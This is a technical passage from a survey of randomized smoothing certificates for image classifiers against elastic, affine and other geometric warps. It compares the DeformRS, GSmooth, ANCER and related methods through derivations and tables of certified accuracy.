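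The method of Li and colleagues gives a genuine image certificate, but it is much slower than DeformRS. Alfarra and colleagues timed the two methods on CIFAR-10 images that both classified correctly. The method of Li and colleagues took about 3 times as long for shifts, which Li and colleagues treat as resolvable. It took 37 times as long for rotations and 77 times as long for scalings.

Li and colleagues note that the approach works for any transformation whose pixel values change continuously with its parameters. That includes cosine fields and splines, but the number of warps to check multiplies with each added parameter. Only ten values for each of the eight parameters of the smallest cosine family would give 100 million warped pictures. If each needed 10,000 noisy copies, one image would take about three years at the speed of the DeformRS experiments. The method can stop early when a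 check succeeds or fails, but this would not save enough time.

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, avoid the grid by training a network to imitate the transformation. The surrogate network has the form

τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)),

where F₁ encodes the parameters θ, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns the sum back into a picture. The point of the design is the sum in the middle. If changing an attack's parameters always moved the encoding of the arriving image in the same way as changing θ does, attack and noise would add inside the network.

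Real transformations only roughly behave like this, so the classifier adds a second kind of noise to the encoding to cover the remainder. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the noise on the parameters and σ₂ that of the noise on the encoding. For a linear F₁, the certified radius is (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))/(2M), where M is the largest value over the allowed attacks of

√(1/σ₁² + r²/σ₂²).

The quantity r measures how much the two movements of the encoding differ. If r is zero, the formula gives the usual Gaussian radius. With σ₁ = 0.25, σ₂ = 0.1 and r = 1, the radius is 2.7 times smaller than that.

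Hao and colleagues obtained the first certificates for several transformations that have no simple formula. On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy was 44.6% for zoom blur and 45.3% for pixelation. They did not test elastic warps. Their other robustness test used six kinds of damage from CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of corrupted photographs, but not the set's elastic distortion.

In principle, a surrogate could learn to imitate a cosine or spline warp, and the certificate for the real warp would then depend on how accurate the imitation is. Hao and colleagues prove that a small enough error reduces the certified radius only in proportion to the error, and they consider the effect negligible in practice. But the proof requires a bound on the error for every allowed warp of the image, and it's much easier to measure a trained network's error on examples than to bound it everywhere. Errors are also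 far easier to miss for an elastic warp with 8 or 32 parameters than for a blur with one.

By contrast, *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) covers only resolvable transformations. It follows a path from the unchanged image to the attacked one and bounds how fast the top label's probability can fall along it. For each parameter value on a grid, the method draws samples and finds the base classifier for which this probability would fall fastest. The method works for combinations of transformations where γ_α is too complicated for a formula, and the certified set of parameters need not be a ball.

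Korzh and colleagues' method would suit affine maps, which are resolvable but not additive, though resampling would still need separate treatment. The method only handles resolvable transformations, which rules out cosine fields, and they name this restriction as its main limitation. Their experiments cover brightness, contrast, gamma correction, blur and shifts, but no elastic warps.

Adding parameters can sharply reduce certified accuracy. On ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 49% for shifts of up to 56 pixels, but 9% for shifts of up to 25 pixels combined with contrast changes of up to 20%. They explain that with so much noise, the correct label's probability often falls below one half, and their method then cannot certify anything.

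### When nobody has the original

Researchers normally compute a certificate for a clean test image x, which guarantees that no allowed warp of x changes the classifier's answer. A deployed classifier receives only an image y, which may already be a warped version of some unknown x. If it computes a certificate for y, the guarantee covers warps of y.

For shifts and rotations, a certificate computed for the warped image y is nearly as good as one computed for the original x. Apart from resampling and lost edges, x is itself a warp of y, with the opposite parameter. If the certified radius of y exceeds the size of the attack, x and y receive the same label. Changing the sign of an elastic warp's displacements does not generally reverse it, however, because the reverse warp must start from where the pixels have moved. The reverse of a cosine field is usually outside the family, so a certificate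 computed for y need not cover x. Fischer and colleagues obtain one of their guarantees by computing the inverse of the transformation when the image arrives.

A certificate for y also can't show whether anyone attacked y. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, stress that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest image with a different label, and that an attacked image can have a certificate too. A classifier that always gives the same label with 75% confidence would certify every image it received. If a warp has already pushed an image well into the wrong class, a large radius only means that further warps within that radius won't change the wrong label.

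### Building an image certificate for elastic warps

The composition gap disappears for families in which composing two warps adds their parameters, and some elastic families have this property. In a row ripple, the sideways displacement is any smooth function of the row. A second ripple leaves every pixel in its row, so the two functions add. Swirls, which turn each ring of pixels around the centre by its own angle, work the same way, much like the twists of Chu and colleagues. With the coefficients of such a function as its parameters, DeformRS-Par would keep its full radius on arriving images, except for the effects of resampling. However, these families are limited, since a ripple followed by a swirl belongs to neither.

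Pixel noise can pay for the resampling error. Suppose the classifier adds noise of standard deviation σ to the warp parameters and noise of standard deviation τ to the pixel values. Let M be the largest l2 difference between a noisy copy of the arriving image and the copy that the parameter certificate assumes, over all draws of the warp noise. An attack of length ‖α‖ then leaves the answer unchanged if

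‖α‖/σ + M/τ < Φ⁻¹(pA).

The proof applies the Gaussian argument twice, once to the parameters and once to the pixels. Fischer and colleagues also base their guarantees on bounds on the interpolation error, some of which are statistical.

With 100,000 samples, the right-hand side cannot exceed 3.81. If τ = 0.5 and M = 0.5, resampling subtracts 1.0 from that, leaving about three quarters of the largest possible radius. For the black-and-white picture with half-pixel shifts, M = 2.0, so resampling subtracts 4.0, which is more than the maximum, and no certified radius remains.

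M can also include the composition gap, which gives a way to test the cosine family. In the earlier example, the gap moves the edge in the middle of the picture by 0.5 pixels, which is an l2 difference of 2.8. At τ = 0.5, this would use up 5.7, which is more than the largest possible radius. Even at τ = 1, where the pixel noise is as large as the full range from black to white, it would use up 2.8 and leave about a quarter of that radius. Most photographs have softer edges than this picture, which makes the difference smaller, but they also have many more edges, which makes it larger.

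## How noise level and noise shape trade radius against accuracy

The main setting in a smoothing certificate is σ, the standard deviation of the noise. When the noise moves pixel coordinates, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA), where pA is the lower bound on the top label's probability. A larger σ increases the radius for a given pA, but it also distorts the images more, which lowers pA. To certify a field norm of 3 pixels on CIFAR-10, for example, the base classifier must give the same label to 97% of the warped copies at σ = 1.6 pixels, but to only 83% at σ = 3.2 pixels. In the experiments of Alfarra and colleagues, 63.23% of test images passed at the lower σ and 59.40% at the higher.

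### The ceiling on the radius

The ceiling of 3.81σ on the certified radius follows from the binomial test. If a label's true probability were p, all n noisy copies would receive it with probability pⁿ. Even when all n copies do receive the label, the test rules out only those values of p for which pⁿ is below the permitted failure rate of 0.001, so the lower bound on p is at most 0.001^(1/n). Using a million samples instead of the usual 100,000 would take ten times the computing time and raise the ceiling by only 14%, to 4.35σ.

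The ceiling explains why certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero in the tables of Alfarra and colleagues. At a noise level of 0.1 (in units of half the image's width), the ceiling on CIFAR-10 is 6.1 pixels, and certified accuracy drops from 32.10% at a radius of 6 pixels to zero at 7. On MNIST the ceiling is 5.3 pixels, and certified accuracy drops from 31.02% at 5 pixels to zero at 6. For cosine fields at the same noise level, the ceiling is 0.38, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 39.66% at 0.3 to zero at 0.4.

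These zeros are therefore weak evidence about how robust the images are. A radius of 6 pixels is so close to the largest radius that can be certified at this noise level that a single deviating copy would prevent certification. So 32.10% of the CIFAR-10 images received the correct label on all 100,000 scrambled copies, and stronger noise might have given many of them a larger radius.

With uniform noise, the certified radius cannot exceed λ, the largest value the noise can take. One published row contradicts this limit by listing a certified accuracy of 17% at 180 degrees for ImageNet rotations with λ = 90 degrees. Either the row is mislabeled or its figures are wrong.

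### Noise levels for general fields

The plots for DeformRS-VF stop at noise 0.5, but a table in the appendix continues to 0.9. These are some of its rows, with radii in pixels:

| Noise | MNIST, radius 1 | MNIST, radius 5 | MNIST, average radius | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | CIFAR-10, radius 5 | CIFAR-10, radius 10 | CIFAR-10, average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.41% | 31.02% | 4.01 | 75.83% | 46.90% | 0% | 3.73 |
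| 0.2 | 79.26% | 26.22% | 3.42 | 66.77% | 51.13% | 29.29% | 5.58 |
| 0.3 | 23.04% | 6.79% | 1.05 | 61.84% | 50.02% | 35.55% | 6.98 |
| 0.5 | 12.96% | 5.27% | 0.70 | 56.18% | 49.02% | 40.58% | 9.67 |
| 0.7 | 11.23% | 6.86% | 0.92 | 53.37% | 48.39% | 42.35% | 12.47 |
| 0.9 | 11.45% | 8.20% | 1.26 | 50.69% | 46.80% | 41.83% | 14.61 |

On MNIST there is hardly any trade-off. The lowest noise level gives the best certified accuracy at every radius up to 5 pixels. At noise levels of 0.5 and above, the classifier does about as well as one that always predicts "1", the most common digit in the test set.

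On CIFAR-10, the best noise level rises with the radius, from 0.1 for radii up to 4 pixels to 0.2 at 5 pixels and 0.7 at 10. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) describe the same problem for pixel noise in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. They found that the noise level giving the largest radius varies widely from image to image, so no single level does well at both small and large radii.

The average radius can be misleading. On CIFAR-10 it nearly quadruples as noise increases, even though it counts misclassified images as zero and certified accuracy at 1 pixel falls by a third. At noise 0.9 the classifier gets only about half the images right, but those have an average radius of about 28 pixels. A user who needs correct answers on most images would prefer the lowest noise level, despite its smaller average radius of 3.73 pixels.

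### Does colour explain the difference?

Noise of 0.9 on a 32-pixel photograph means a standard deviation of 14.4 pixels in each direction, so only about 40% of the sampling points land inside the picture. Surprisingly, a network can still label half of such images correctly.

Alfarra and colleagues suggest that colour is the reason. They noticed that some CIFAR-10 images had large certified radii and withstood visible warps, and they believe colour images are easier to tell apart because the network can use colour as well as texture. Scrambling preserves colour proportions. With some 400 sampling points inside the picture, the share of blue in a noisy copy stays within a few percentage points of its expected value, so a classifier that relies on that share would give nearly every copy the same label, which would produce large radii. Handwritten digits are all white on black, and the amount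 of ink is little help in identifying the digit.

But some of the layout survives. Even at noise 0.9, a pixel at the left edge whose sampling point lands inside the picture takes its value from the left half about three times in four. A network could still detect a blue top above a green bottom. The collapse on MNIST also already happens at noise 0.3, where the displacements have a standard deviation of 4.2 pixels on a 28-pixel image. Poor training at that noise level could be part of the cause. Repeating the experiment on greyscale CIFAR-10 would separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

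### Noise levels for cosine fields

The smooth warps of the cosine family, with eight coefficients, allow a better bargain on photographs. The radii in this table limit the change in the coefficient vector:

| Noise | MNIST, radius 0.1 | MNIST, radius 0.5 | MNIST, average radius | CIFAR-10, radius 0.1 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.58% | 0% | 0.30 | 83.23% | 0% | 0.24 |
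| 0.2 | 96.20% | 18.83% | 0.38 | 79.42% | 25.17% | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 92.40% | 22.52% | 0.36 | 74.47% | 37.21% | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 86.93% | 15.07% | 0.31 | 69.92% | 42.21% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 69.10% | 12.05% | 0.25 | 66.75% | 44.11% | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 49.16% | 7.31% | 0.17 | 62.78% | 43.72% | 0.47 |

On CIFAR-10, raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.6 lowers accuracy at the smallest radius by 20 percentage points and doubles the average radius. Most of that increase in radius comes by noise 0.4, and the average then rises only from 0.43 to 0.47. On MNIST, the average radius peaks at noise 0.2.

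Strong cosine noise can fold the picture over itself, so that part of it appears mirrored. If the cosine weights were all 1, as the accuracy figures suggest, a half-wave that squeezes the middle of the picture would cause a fold once its coefficient exceeded 0.64. This would almost never happen at noise 0.1, but would affect roughly a quarter of the random warps at noise 0.6. Folding could do more harm to a digit, whose identity depends on its outline, than to a photograph of a frog.

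### What the size of the noise implies

At the same σ, independent noise on every coordinate produces a random field about 16 times as large as noise on eight cosine coefficients does (45σ against 2.8σ), if the cosine transform preserves lengths. The formula for the certified radius is the same for both. Raising σ 16-fold for the cosine noise would make its fields about as large as the independent ones, and if pA were then the same, its certified radius would be 16 times larger.

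But pA may differ, because fields of equal norm can do very different amounts of damage. A field with a norm of 45 pixels can shift a whole 32 by 32 picture sideways by 1.4 pixels, or it can move each pixel that distance in its own random direction. Networks usually classify the shifted picture more accurately, so the real advantage of smooth noise may exceed 16. However, the larger radius applies only to mixtures of the eight patterns, so the cosine certificate does not cover a field with even a slight ripple outside them.

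### Correlated noise

The noise can also move every coordinate while making neighbouring pixels move together, which is a compromise between noise on every coordinate and noise on a few patterns.

Let z be a list of independent standard normal numbers, and let the displacement noise be ε = Lz, where L is an invertible matrix. The covariance of ε is then Σ = LLᵀ. As a function of z, the classifier has ordinary independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attack that moves the coordinates by ψ moves z by L⁻¹ψ, so the usual theorem applies to the length of L⁻¹ψ. The answer stays the same as long as

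√(ψᵀΣ⁻¹ψ) < ½ (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) proves this for pixel values and any positive definite covariance. The proof places no conditions on the base classifier, so it also holds for coordinates.

The certified set is an ellipsoid. Its shape is easiest to see if the noise has the same statistics across the whole picture and continues as a mirror image beyond the edges, because the noise in each cosine pattern is then independent of the rest. If sᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise in pattern i and aᵢ is the attack's coefficient for that pattern, the condition becomes

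√(sum over i of (aᵢ/sᵢ)²) < ½ (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The ellipsoid allows larger attacks in patterns where the noise is larger, so smooth noise makes it long for smooth fields and short for rough ones. If all the sᵢ are equal, the ellipsoid is the ball of DeformRS-VF. If sᵢ shrinks to zero for all the fast patterns and stays equal for the slow ones, the ellipsoid flattens into the truncated cosine family.

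### Blurred noise as an example

The random warps that Simard and colleagues used for training are a natural choice of correlated noise, with Gaussian random numbers in place of uniform ones. A Gaussian blur of width b multiplies a wave of wavelength ℓ by exp(−2π²b²/ℓ²). At b = 4 pixels, a wave of 29 pixels keeps 69% of its amplitude and a wave of 7.25 pixels keeps 0.2%.

Blurred noise alone is so weak in the patterns that vary fastest across the image that a trace of roughness, too small to see, would put an attack outside the ellipsoid. Adding a little independent noise to every coordinate fixes this. The table gives the largest certified field norms, in pixels, for 29 by 29 digits. It compares blurred noise with the training settings of Simard and colleagues, plus independent noise of 0.2 pixels, to purely independent noise of the same overall size, about 1.7 pixels per coordinate. Both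 cases assume pA = 0.99.

| Attack | Blurred noise | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the whole picture | 45.7 | 4.0 |
| One half-wave across the picture | 41.6 | 4.0 |
| Wave of 29 pixels | 31.4 | 4.0 |
| Wave of 14.5 pixels | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| Wave of 7.25 pixels | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Finest speckle | 0.5 | 4.0 |

Dividing a norm by 29 gives the typical movement of a pixel. The blurred noise covers shifts of up to 1.6 pixels, compared with 0.14 for the independent noise, but it loses most of the protection against small local changes.

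The exchange looks worthwhile for elastic warps. With blurred noise, a typical warp from Simard and colleagues' recipe would fall inside the ellipsoid at up to 24% of full strength, where a typical pixel moves by about 0.4 pixels in each direction. With independent noise, the limit is 6%. This comparison probably understates the advantage of blurred noise, because it leaves digits legible and should therefore give a higher pA.

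No published experiment appears to have tested correlated noise of this kind on image warps. The closest is the cosine family of Alfarra and colleagues, which has noise in only eight patterns. The test would need no new theory and little new code. Sampling the noise only requires a blur, and a cosine transform of the attack's field shows whether the field lies inside the ellipsoid.

The usual measure of an ellipsoid's size would not show the benefit of blurred noise. Eiras and colleagues compare ellipsoids by volume, expressed as the geometric mean of the half-axes. In the example, blurred noise scores less than a seventh as high as independent noise by this measure, because most of the 1,682 directions are rough and the ellipsoid is short in those directions. For elastic warps, reporting how much of a realistic warp fits inside the ellipsoid would be more useful.

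### Ellipsoids for pixel values

Work on ellipsoidal certificates has so far focused on pixel values and learned features. Eiras and colleagues choose a separate noise level for every pixel of every image. With standard noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at a pixel-value radius of 0.5 from 51% to 77%. Choosing one noise level per image, shared by all its pixels, raised it to 62%, so adapting the noise to each image and varying it across pixels both helped. These figures are based only on the largest ball inside each ellipsoid.

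Correlated pixel noise is harder to choose, because a full covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of pixel values. Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *RANCER*, take the directions from the curvature of the network's loss around each image and use more noise where the loss curves most. They report better certified accuracy than *ANCER* on CIFAR-10. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, prove the certificate for any invertible mixing matrix and many noise distributions, but avoid correlations in practice because an ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. Instead, they vary the noise strength by pixel, using a fixed pattern with less noise at the centre, a map learned for the whole dataset, or a map that a small network generates for each image. The two learned versions also set a separate mean for the noise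 at each pixel, which need not be zero. They report improvements in certified accuracy of up to 182.6% at large radii.

Randomized Manifold Smoothing, the method of Niazi and colleagues, estimates the noise covariance from similar images. If the neighbours of an image vary with variance λ along some direction, the ellipsoid extends √λ × σΦ⁻¹(pA) in that direction. At σ = 1, their smile detector had a certified accuracy of 86% on 100 test faces. With equal noise, the detector answered "no smile" every time, and its certified accuracy was 45%. On the task of labelling each pixel of a face, certified pixel accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 84.27% with shaped noise and 26.87% with equal noise.

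For a fairer comparison, Niazi and colleagues also tested both kinds of noise at the same overall size. They conclude that much of the benefit comes from confining the noise to directions in which real images vary, and that scaling it by the observed variance helps further. This is encouraging for warps because blurred displacement noise follows the same principle.

The method doesn't transfer directly to elastic warps. Niazi and colleagues note that it suits aligned faces better than raw natural images, where an object may be anywhere in the frame, and that such shifts need further research. One could instead align each image with its neighbours and use the covariance of the resulting displacement fields for the noise. The ellipsoid would then be long in the directions of warps that occur in the data.

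A more drastic option is to discard the unwanted directions before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer et al., 2023) projects the input onto a low-dimensional space, smooths there, and then computes the certified region in the original space. A change that the projection removes can't affect the answer, so the region includes directions that a truncated family leaves out. For displacement fields, this would work only if the classifier received the field's coordinates, because a classifier that receives only the warped image can't remove the rough part of the field.

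### When the noise may depend on the image

Choosing the noise separately for each image can invalidate a certificate. The proof compares one smoothed classifier's predictions on the original image and the attacked image. If the system chooses different noise for the attacked image, the two predictions come from different classifiers and the theorem doesn't apply.

Niazi et al. and Hong et al. avoid this by choosing the noise from the original image and keeping it fixed while the input changes. Hong et al. argue that this makes the certificate sound, and it does for that fixed classifier. But a deployed system that receives an attacked image can't run that classifier, because it doesn't have the original image from which to choose the noise.

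Eiras and colleagues deal with the problem by storing every certified region and checking new regions against the stored ones. If two regions with different labels overlap, the procedure shrinks one or abstains. The answers can therefore depend on the order of the images, and memory use keeps growing. Certification on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.7 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 seconds for fixed noise.

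Sun and colleagues prove a simpler condition, which lets the noise level differ between images as long as it is constant within the certified region around each one. They use one smoothed classifier to choose the noise level and another to choose the label. If the choice of noise level is certified up to a radius Rσ and the label up to Rc, the whole system is certified up to the smaller of the two. The two failure probabilities add up, so each step gets half of the permitted 0.001. The extra step adds about 60% to the computing time. On CIFAR-10, the method achieved a relative improvement of 15.6% to 20% over earlier image-dependent methods at pixel-value radii between 0.5 and 1.

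Blurred noise with fixed settings avoids the issue because it is the same for all images. The parameter certificates of DeformRS also avoid it, even with image-dependent noise, because the classifier has the original image and a covariance computed from it does not change. If the classifier instead receives an image that is already warped, image-dependent noise causes the same problem again.

### From field norm to maximum displacement

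A limit on how far each pixel moves is easier to understand than a limit on the field's norm, but certifying it through the norm requires a radius that grows with the number of pixels. If every vector in a field on an N-pixel image has length δ, the field's norm is δ√N. If δ instead limits each coordinate separately, as in most of the experiments of Ruoss and colleagues, the norm can reach δ√(2N). The table shows what is needed to cover every field with δ = 0.4 pixels.

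| Image width | Field norm if δ limits vector length | Field norm if δ limits each coordinate | Smallest σ for the coordinate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 pixels | 11.2 | 15.8 | 4.2 |
| 32 pixels | 12.8 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| 224 pixels | 89.6 | 126.7 | 33.3 |

The last column assumes that all 100,000 copies receive the same label, and its values are always about 15% of the picture's width. Covering movements up to a fixed share of the width takes noise that is a larger share of the width at higher resolutions. For movements of 1% of the width, the noise must be at least 12% of the width on a 32-pixel image and at least 83% on a 224-pixel one. A larger image also gives the network more pixels to average over, so the network may tolerate more noise, but no published DeformRS-VF result shows how much.

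The required norm on CIFAR-10 is 18.1 pixels, but the published table stops at 10. The average certified radius gives some idea of the accuracy at 18.1 pixels, because it equals the area under the certified accuracy curve. At noise 0.9, the average is 14.61 pixels. Radii up to 10 pixels contribute about 4.7 of that, so the other 9.9 must come from radii between 10 pixels and the ceiling of 54.9. Certified accuracy is 41.83% at 10 pixels and cannot rise at larger radii, so it must still be at least about 18% at 18.1 pixels to produce that much area. A straight-line decline would put it near 35%.

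This is better than the small radii at low noise would suggest. The exact verifier of Ruoss and colleagues certified 38% of CIFAR-10 images at the same limit, for a network that was only 42.60% accurate. The two approaches may be comparable on photographs, but the smoothing result is a parameter certificate, and with 14-pixel noise it is unlikely to carry over to images that are already warped when the classifier receives them. Smoothing does far worse on MNIST, where the exact verifier certified 89% of digits. It certifies at most 5.16% even at a norm of 10 pixels, well below the required 15.8.

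### Can a different noise distribution help?

The factor √(2N) isn't specific to Gaussian noise. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies smoothing that adds independent noise from the same distribution to each of d numbers. If the attack may change every number by up to a fixed amount, the largest amount that smoothing can certify shrinks as 1/√d for any symmetric, continuous distribution with a given variance. Gaussian noise already achieves that rate, so other distributions can increase the certified amount only by a constant factor.

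Their proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of all d numbers. The noise changes the sum by about σ√d. An attack that adds ε to every number changes it by dε, so an ε of about σ/√d is enough to change the answer. For pixel coordinates, this attack is a tiny diagonal shift of the whole picture. Real networks usually tolerate such shifts, but a proof that uses only the class probabilities must also cover classifiers that don't.

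A certificate that uses more information can avoid the limit. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) also estimate the gradient of the smoothed classifier, which rules out many of these worst cases. They prove that using all the higher derivatives would extend the certified region to exactly where the top label's probability stays above one half. In practice they used only the gradient, which gave a small improvement for general l2-bounded attacks and a larger one for attacks confined to one colour channel. The larger improvement suggests that gradients might also help against attacks confined to smooth fields.

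The theorem of Kumar and colleagues doesn't cover correlated noise, but correlation doesn't lower the average variance needed if the attack may be rough. Suppose the ellipsoid ψᵀΣ⁻¹ψ ≤ r², where Σ is the noise covariance and r = ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), contains every field that moves each of the d coordinates by up to δ. The average of ψᵀΣ⁻¹ψ over the fields that move each coordinate by exactly +δ or −δ is δ² tr(Σ⁻¹), which therefore can't exceed r². Since tr(Σ) tr(Σ⁻¹) ≥ d², the average variance tr(Σ)/d is at least dδ²/r², exactly what independent noise needs.

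A limit on roughness changes this. Suppose that neighbouring displacements may differ by at most γ in each component, as in the flow limit of Ruoss and colleagues. One can choose Gaussian noise for which

ψᵀΣ⁻¹ψ = A × (squared field norm) + B × (sum of squared differences between neighbours),

with positive constants A and B. On a 32 by 32 image there are 2,048 coordinates and 3,968 differences, so every allowed field has ψᵀΣ⁻¹ψ ≤ 2,048Aδ² + 3,968Bγ². The certificate covers all of them if this is below r².

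With δ = 0.4, γ = 0.1 and pA = 0.99, independent noise would need a standard deviation of 7.8 pixels. Correlated noise would need only about 2.7 pixels if the two terms share the allowance r² equally. Smoothing with the correlated noise would then certify the same set of smooth fields that Ruoss and colleagues verify, although this would still be a parameter certificate. No experiment appears to have tested whether a network can correctly label 99% of copies warped by this noise.

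## What a general warp certificate guarantees for rotations, shifts and scalings

A certificate for every displacement field also covers rotations, shifts and scalings, since each of them moves the pixels by some field. Their sizes are easy to picture, so they offer a practical way to measure how much a certificate loses by being general. This measure slightly undervalues general certificates, which also cover local changes that no rotation certificate does. It is still relevant, because a classifier meant to tolerate a curled page should also tolerate a slightly tilted one.

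### What the field norm allows

On an image of N pixels, a shift of t pixels has a field norm of t√N, or 32t on CIFAR-10. A rotation by θ moves a pixel at distance r from the centre by 2r sin(θ/2), and scaling by a factor α moves it by |α − 1|r. On a 32 by 32 image, the squared distances r² add up to about 174,600, whose square root is 418, so the field norm is 836 sin(θ/2) for a rotation and 418|α − 1| for a scaling.

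| Change to the whole picture | Field norm in pixels | Largest change within a norm of 2 | Largest change within a norm of 3.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 5 pixels | 160 | 0.06 pixels | 0.12 pixels |
| Rotation by 10° | 73 | 0.27° | 0.51° |
| Scaling by 20% | 84 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

DeformRS-VF certified 69.48% of CIFAR-10 images at a norm of 2, and its average radius was 3.73 at the lowest noise level. DeformRS-Par certified translations of up to 5 pixels with a certified accuracy of 88.8%. This shift is 80 times the largest one that a norm of 2 allows, and the certificate holds for a larger share of the images.

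Even the strongest noise that Alfarra and colleagues tried, with a standard deviation of 14.4 pixels, is too weak to certify a 10-degree rotation through the field norm, which would need at least 19 pixels. A 5-pixel shift would need a standard deviation of 42 pixels, more than the width of the picture. With their strongest noise, they certified 41.83% of images at a norm of 10, which covers shifts of up to 0.31 pixels, rotations of up to 1.4 degrees and scalings of up to 2.4%. Higher resolution makes certification harder, because the field norm of a given rotation grows with the square of the picture's width, while noise that is a fixed share of the width grows only in proportion to it.

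A 2-pixel shift moves every pixel by a vector of squared length 4, so its norm for an M by N image is √(4MN) = 2√(MN), or 64 on CIFAR-10. Alfarra and colleagues use the formula √(2MN), which gives 45 and is too low. The correction strengthens their argument that the general certificate covers only imperceptible shifts.

A limit on each pixel's movement, like the one Ruoss and colleagues verify, suits rotations, shifts and scalings better. A limit of 0.4 pixels horizontally and 0.4 vertically allows rotations of about 1.5 degrees on a 32 by 32 image, except at pixels that would sample outside the frame.

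### What the affine certificate allows

The affine family contains all three changes, and it has only six parameters. For a rotation by θ, the squares of the entries add up to 4 − 4 cos θ, so the affine norm is

√(4 − 4 cos θ) = 2√2 sin(θ/2).

Scaling by a factor α has an affine norm of √2|α − 1|. A shift's norm is its length divided by half the image's width, so a 5-pixel shift on CIFAR-10 has a norm of 0.31.

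The appendix to Alfarra and colleagues' paper lists affine certified accuracy at radii 0.1 apart, using the best noise level for each radius. Most of these norms fall between two listed radii, so the true certified accuracy lies between the two neighbouring entries.

| Largest change on CIFAR-10 | Affine norm | Certified accuracy, affine certificate | Certified accuracy, dedicated certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
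| Rotation by 10° | 0.25 | 77–86% | 91.82% |
| Scaling by 20% | 0.28 | 77–86% | 90.30% |
| Shift by 5 pixels | 0.31 | 65–77% | 88.80% |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.73 | 10–18% | 88.75% |

For rotations of 10 degrees, the affine certificate falls 6 to 15 percentage points below the dedicated one, which may be acceptable for a single network that also handles shifts, scalings and shears. At 30 degrees it is nearly useless. The contrast is sharper on MNIST, where the affine certificate covers 97% to 98% of images at 10 degrees, about as many as the dedicated one, but less than 8% at 30 degrees, compared with 96.85% for the dedicated one.

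The collapse comes mostly from the other affine changes the certificate must cover, not from rotation itself. A certificate of radius 0.73 guarantees that no affine change up to that size alters the answer, and the ball contains much harsher changes than a 30-degree rotation. These include a shift of nearly 12 pixels on a 32-pixel image, a twofold enlargement, and a shear that tilts vertical lines by 36 degrees. An image can be safe under rotation and still fail because of one of these. Unequal noise on the six entries would help if the harsh directions are known in advance, since the certified region would then be an ellipsoid.

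On ImageNet, the affine certificates of Alfarra and colleagues cover rotations of at most 9.3 degrees, because their strongest affine noise, 0.06, limits the radius to 0.229. For scalings of up to 15%, the affine certificate covers at most 21.2% of images, whereas the dedicated scaling certificate covers 42.8%. These limits partly reflect the choice of noise, and stronger noise might have given better results.

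The cosine family is closest to elastic warps, but with its 2 by 2 window it contains no rotations or scalings. Both need displacements that grow linearly across the picture, and displacements in this family vary only as half-waves. Strictly speaking, its certificate therefore gives no guarantee for even a one-degree rotation. The family does contain shifts, which allow a comparison across all the DeformRS certificates. The next table uses shifts of up to 3.2 pixels, or 0.2 in units of half the width.

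| Certificate | Number of parameters | Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for shifts of up to 3.2 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 2 | 90–93% |
| Affine maps | 6 | 85.50% |
| Cosine fields | 8 | 69.47%, if the cosine weights are all 1 |
| Every displacement field | 2,048 | 0% at every noise level tested |

Accuracy falls by 16 points from the affine family to the cosine family, although they differ by only two parameters. The kind of warp evidently matters as well as the number of parameters. With all weights equal to 1, cosine noise also displaces pixels more than affine noise of the same standard deviation.

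### Several changes at once

The affine certificate is most useful for combinations, which none of the dedicated certificates covers. Alfarra and colleagues work out two. The first is a shear by a factor s followed by a rotation by θ, and its affine norm is

√(s² − 2s sin θ − 4 cos θ + 4).

For angles of up to 2 degrees and shears of up to 2%, the norm is largest at θ = −2° and s = 0.02, where it is 0.0651. At that radius, DeformRS had a certified accuracy of 91.28% on CIFAR-10 and 43.6% on ImageNet. DeepG, a deterministic verifier from 2019, had reached 54.2% on CIFAR-10. These distortions are small; a 2-degree rotation moves the corner of a 32-pixel picture by less than one pixel. The DeformRS certificate at this radius also covers any shift of up to one pixel, which the comparison does not take into account. However, DeepG's proofs are for ordinary networks and input images that are already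 distorted.

The second combination is a rotation of up to 10 degrees, a scaling of up to 20% and a shift of up to about 5 pixels. If t is the length of the shift, the squared affine norm is

2(α − 1)² + 8α sin²(θ/2) + t².

The norm reaches its maximum of 0.503 at α = 1.2, θ = 10° and t² = 0.1, where the three terms under the square root are 0.080, 0.073 and 0.100. Alfarra and colleagues certified 79.78% of MNIST and 50.41% of CIFAR-10 images at this radius, and they believe they were the first to consider this combination.

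Because the squares of the norms add, the three changes combined have a smaller norm than the sum of their separate norms, which is 0.28 + 0.25 + 0.32 = 0.85. All three together need a smaller radius than a single rotation by 30 degrees. However, the 50.41% does not fully apply to images that are already enlarged or shrunk.

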